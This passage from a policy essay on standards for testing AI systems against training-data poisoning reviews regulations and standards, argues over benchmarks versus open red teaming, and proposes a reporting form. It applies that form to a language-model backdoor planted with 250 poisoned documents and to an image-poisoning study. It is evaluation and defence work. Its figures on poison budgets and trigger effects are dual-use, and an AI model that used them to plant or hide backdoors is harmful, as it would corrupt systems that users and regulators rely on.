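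Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, which already apply. They must conduct adversarial testing and evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It is unclear which protocol they should use for poisoning. A developer might satisfy the requirement for adversarial testing with prompts alone, which would rarely reveal a backdoor.

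Draft guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2025 names data poisoning as a security threat to medical devices with AI. It recommends testing that suits the risk, such as penetration testing and fuzz testing. Fuzz testing feeds a program malformed inputs to see whether it fails. These tests might show whether an intruder can reach the training data, but they would not show how much poisoned data it would take to make the device miss a tumour.

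The table shows how far each document goes.

| Document | Status | Test for poisoning | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Published, voluntary | None | None |
| MITRE ATLAS | Online, voluntary | None, but describes attacks to imitate | None |
| OWASP guides | Published, voluntary | One in the testing guide | None with legal force |
| ISO/IEC 42119, part 2 | Published | Depends on the risks the company lists | Left to the test plan |
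| ISO/IEC 42119, part 7 | Early stage | General method for red teaming | Not in its planned scope |
| ISO/IEC 42119, part 8 | Early stage | Excluded | Proposal rules out quantitative details |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not specified | None |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Short clause on poisoning resistance | Clause on acceptance criteria |
| FDA guidance | Draft of January 2025 | Not specified | None |

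### The case for and against one protocol

Supporters of a single benchmark want to rank systems and defences. If every team used the same data, triggers and budget, a buyer could choose the system that resisted best, and researchers could check one another's work. Xu, Xu and Zhu found the fault in BackdoorBench's training schedule because its settings were public. But sharing had also spread the fault to the results of every team that used those models.

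Developers can also tune a defence to a fixed test. If the trigger is always a five-by-five patch, a developer can write a filter for patches of that size and get an excellent score, even though the filter misses a six-by-six patch. This can happen without any dishonesty, because researchers who try many versions of a defence and keep the one with the best score will gradually fit it to the benchmark. Hidden test sets reduce the problem, as they did in TrojAI, but they suit scanners for finished models better than tests of a company's own pipeline, because the company has to receive the poisoned data to train on it.

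Benchmarks also go out of date. ISO/IEC registered its red-teaming project in April 2025, and Souly and colleagues published their 250-document result that October. If the committee had fixed the attacker's budget as a percentage in its first draft, it would have needed to reconsider that choice within six months.

The opposite approach gives the red team a target and lets it look for any way to reach it, including through weaknesses that no benchmark covers. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because it also has to work against unpublished attacks. They acknowledge that this is slow and difficult. It also relies on the researchers to find successful attacks, though they have the most to lose from them.

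The results of free-form tests are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and level of effort. If one team breaks a system in two days and another fails to break a different system in a month, the second system may be safer, or the second team may be less skilled.

Even with a common benchmark, testers may not be able to rank defences. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a defence can be better on one measure and worse on another. Suppose one defence cuts attack success to 5% and clean accuracy to 85%, while another leaves them at 15% and 93%. A hospital and a recycling firm could reasonably choose differently, and a single score would not show why.

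A compromise is to standardise the report and add a profile for each domain. The general standard would list what every team has to disclose, and each profile would fix the details that depend on the type of data. The Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products, already has a similar structure, with general rules and separate "protection profiles" for products such as firewalls and smart cards.

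For example, a profile for image classifiers trained on data from contractors might require budgets of 50, 250 and 500 poisoned images in a set of 50,000. The core test would take 20 training runs, with five at each budget and five on clean data for comparison. The team would then spend a fixed number of days on attacks of its own choice and report them separately. A profile for malware would replace the images with programs and require the team to run each altered file in a sandbox. A profile for phones would set budgets in clients and limit the number of examples on each one.

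The core test would make systems comparable within a domain, and the open part would let the red team look for something new. The main objection is that somebody has to write the profiles and keep them current. Large developers have the most staff to send to committees, and they might favour poisoning budgets that their own systems can withstand. A small firm might not be able to afford 20 training runs. For large language models, even one full-size run costs too much, so that profile would have to specify stand-in models, and it would be uncertain how well their results extrapolate to full-size ones.

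Profiles would not support comparisons between domains either, because a 20% success rate under the malware profile would involve different attackers and different kinds of damage from a 20% rate under the image profile. This matters little to most buyers, who only need to compare products that do the same job.

### A one-page reporting form

Tajalli and colleagues' template for backdoor studies already covers the attack and its effects. An organisation also needs to know how the poison got in and whether anyone noticed. The draft form below covers all of these. As a test, the table applies the form to one result from each of two published studies: Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor in their largest model, and the main CIFAR-10 result in *Sleeper Agent*, where the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

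| Field | Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | *Sleeper Agent* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Gibberish after a trigger phrase | Images with a trigger patch go into a chosen class |
| Access, and control over labels | Adds documents, which have no labels | Alters training images but not their labels |
| Knowledge of the system | Does not need the model's parameters | Designs the poison on a model of his own |
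| Poison budget | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, 0.00016% of the text | 500 of 50,000 images (1%), each slightly altered |
| Model and training | 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 260 billion tokens | Image classifier, trained from scratch |
| Rule for success | Perplexity rises by more than 50 | Model gives the attacker's class |
| Clean control | Same model without the trigger | Separate models trained on clean data |
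| Training runs | 3 | 24, each with a new trigger and pair of classes |
| Result | Rise of more than 200 | 82.05%, with a standard error of 5.80 points |
| Performance without the trigger | Perplexity on the same 300 passages | 92.00%, against 92.16% for clean models |
| Route into the data, and how much arrived | Not tested | Not tested |
| What defenders checked, and what they knew | No defenders | No defenders for this result |
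| Result after clean-up or later training | Not tested on this model | Not tested for this result |
| Harm if the attack succeeds | Slight, by design | Not graded |

Both studies fill the first ten rows, which cover the poison's effect. The next three rows are empty because the researchers put the poison directly into the training set and had no organisation to test.

The filled rows also prevent some bad comparisons. The studies' poisoned shares differ by a factor of more than 6,000, while the counts differ only by a factor of two. The row for the success rule shows that a rise in perplexity can't be ranked against a percentage of misclassified images. The studies also differ in their clean controls, because every model in Souly and colleagues' main experiment contained poison.

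Testers have to judge which results to report on the form. Souly and colleagues tested three amounts of poison, and the attack failed with 100 documents. A company with similar results could submit a form for the failed attack and leave out those that succeeded. The standard would therefore have to require a form for every amount tested, or at least for the smallest that succeeded and the largest that failed.

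The recycling firm would have the opposite gaps. It could fill in the rows on the route into the data and on the defenders, but it trained the poisoned model only once and never tested a clean-up.

A form like this could also help developers comply with Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe the level of cybersecurity for which the developer has tested it. Since an attacker could be among the customers who receive the instructions, the developer could leave out the exact trigger and its filter settings, state that it has done so, and keep them in the technical documentation for regulators. Customers would still see the budget, the number of runs and whether the defenders knew about the test.
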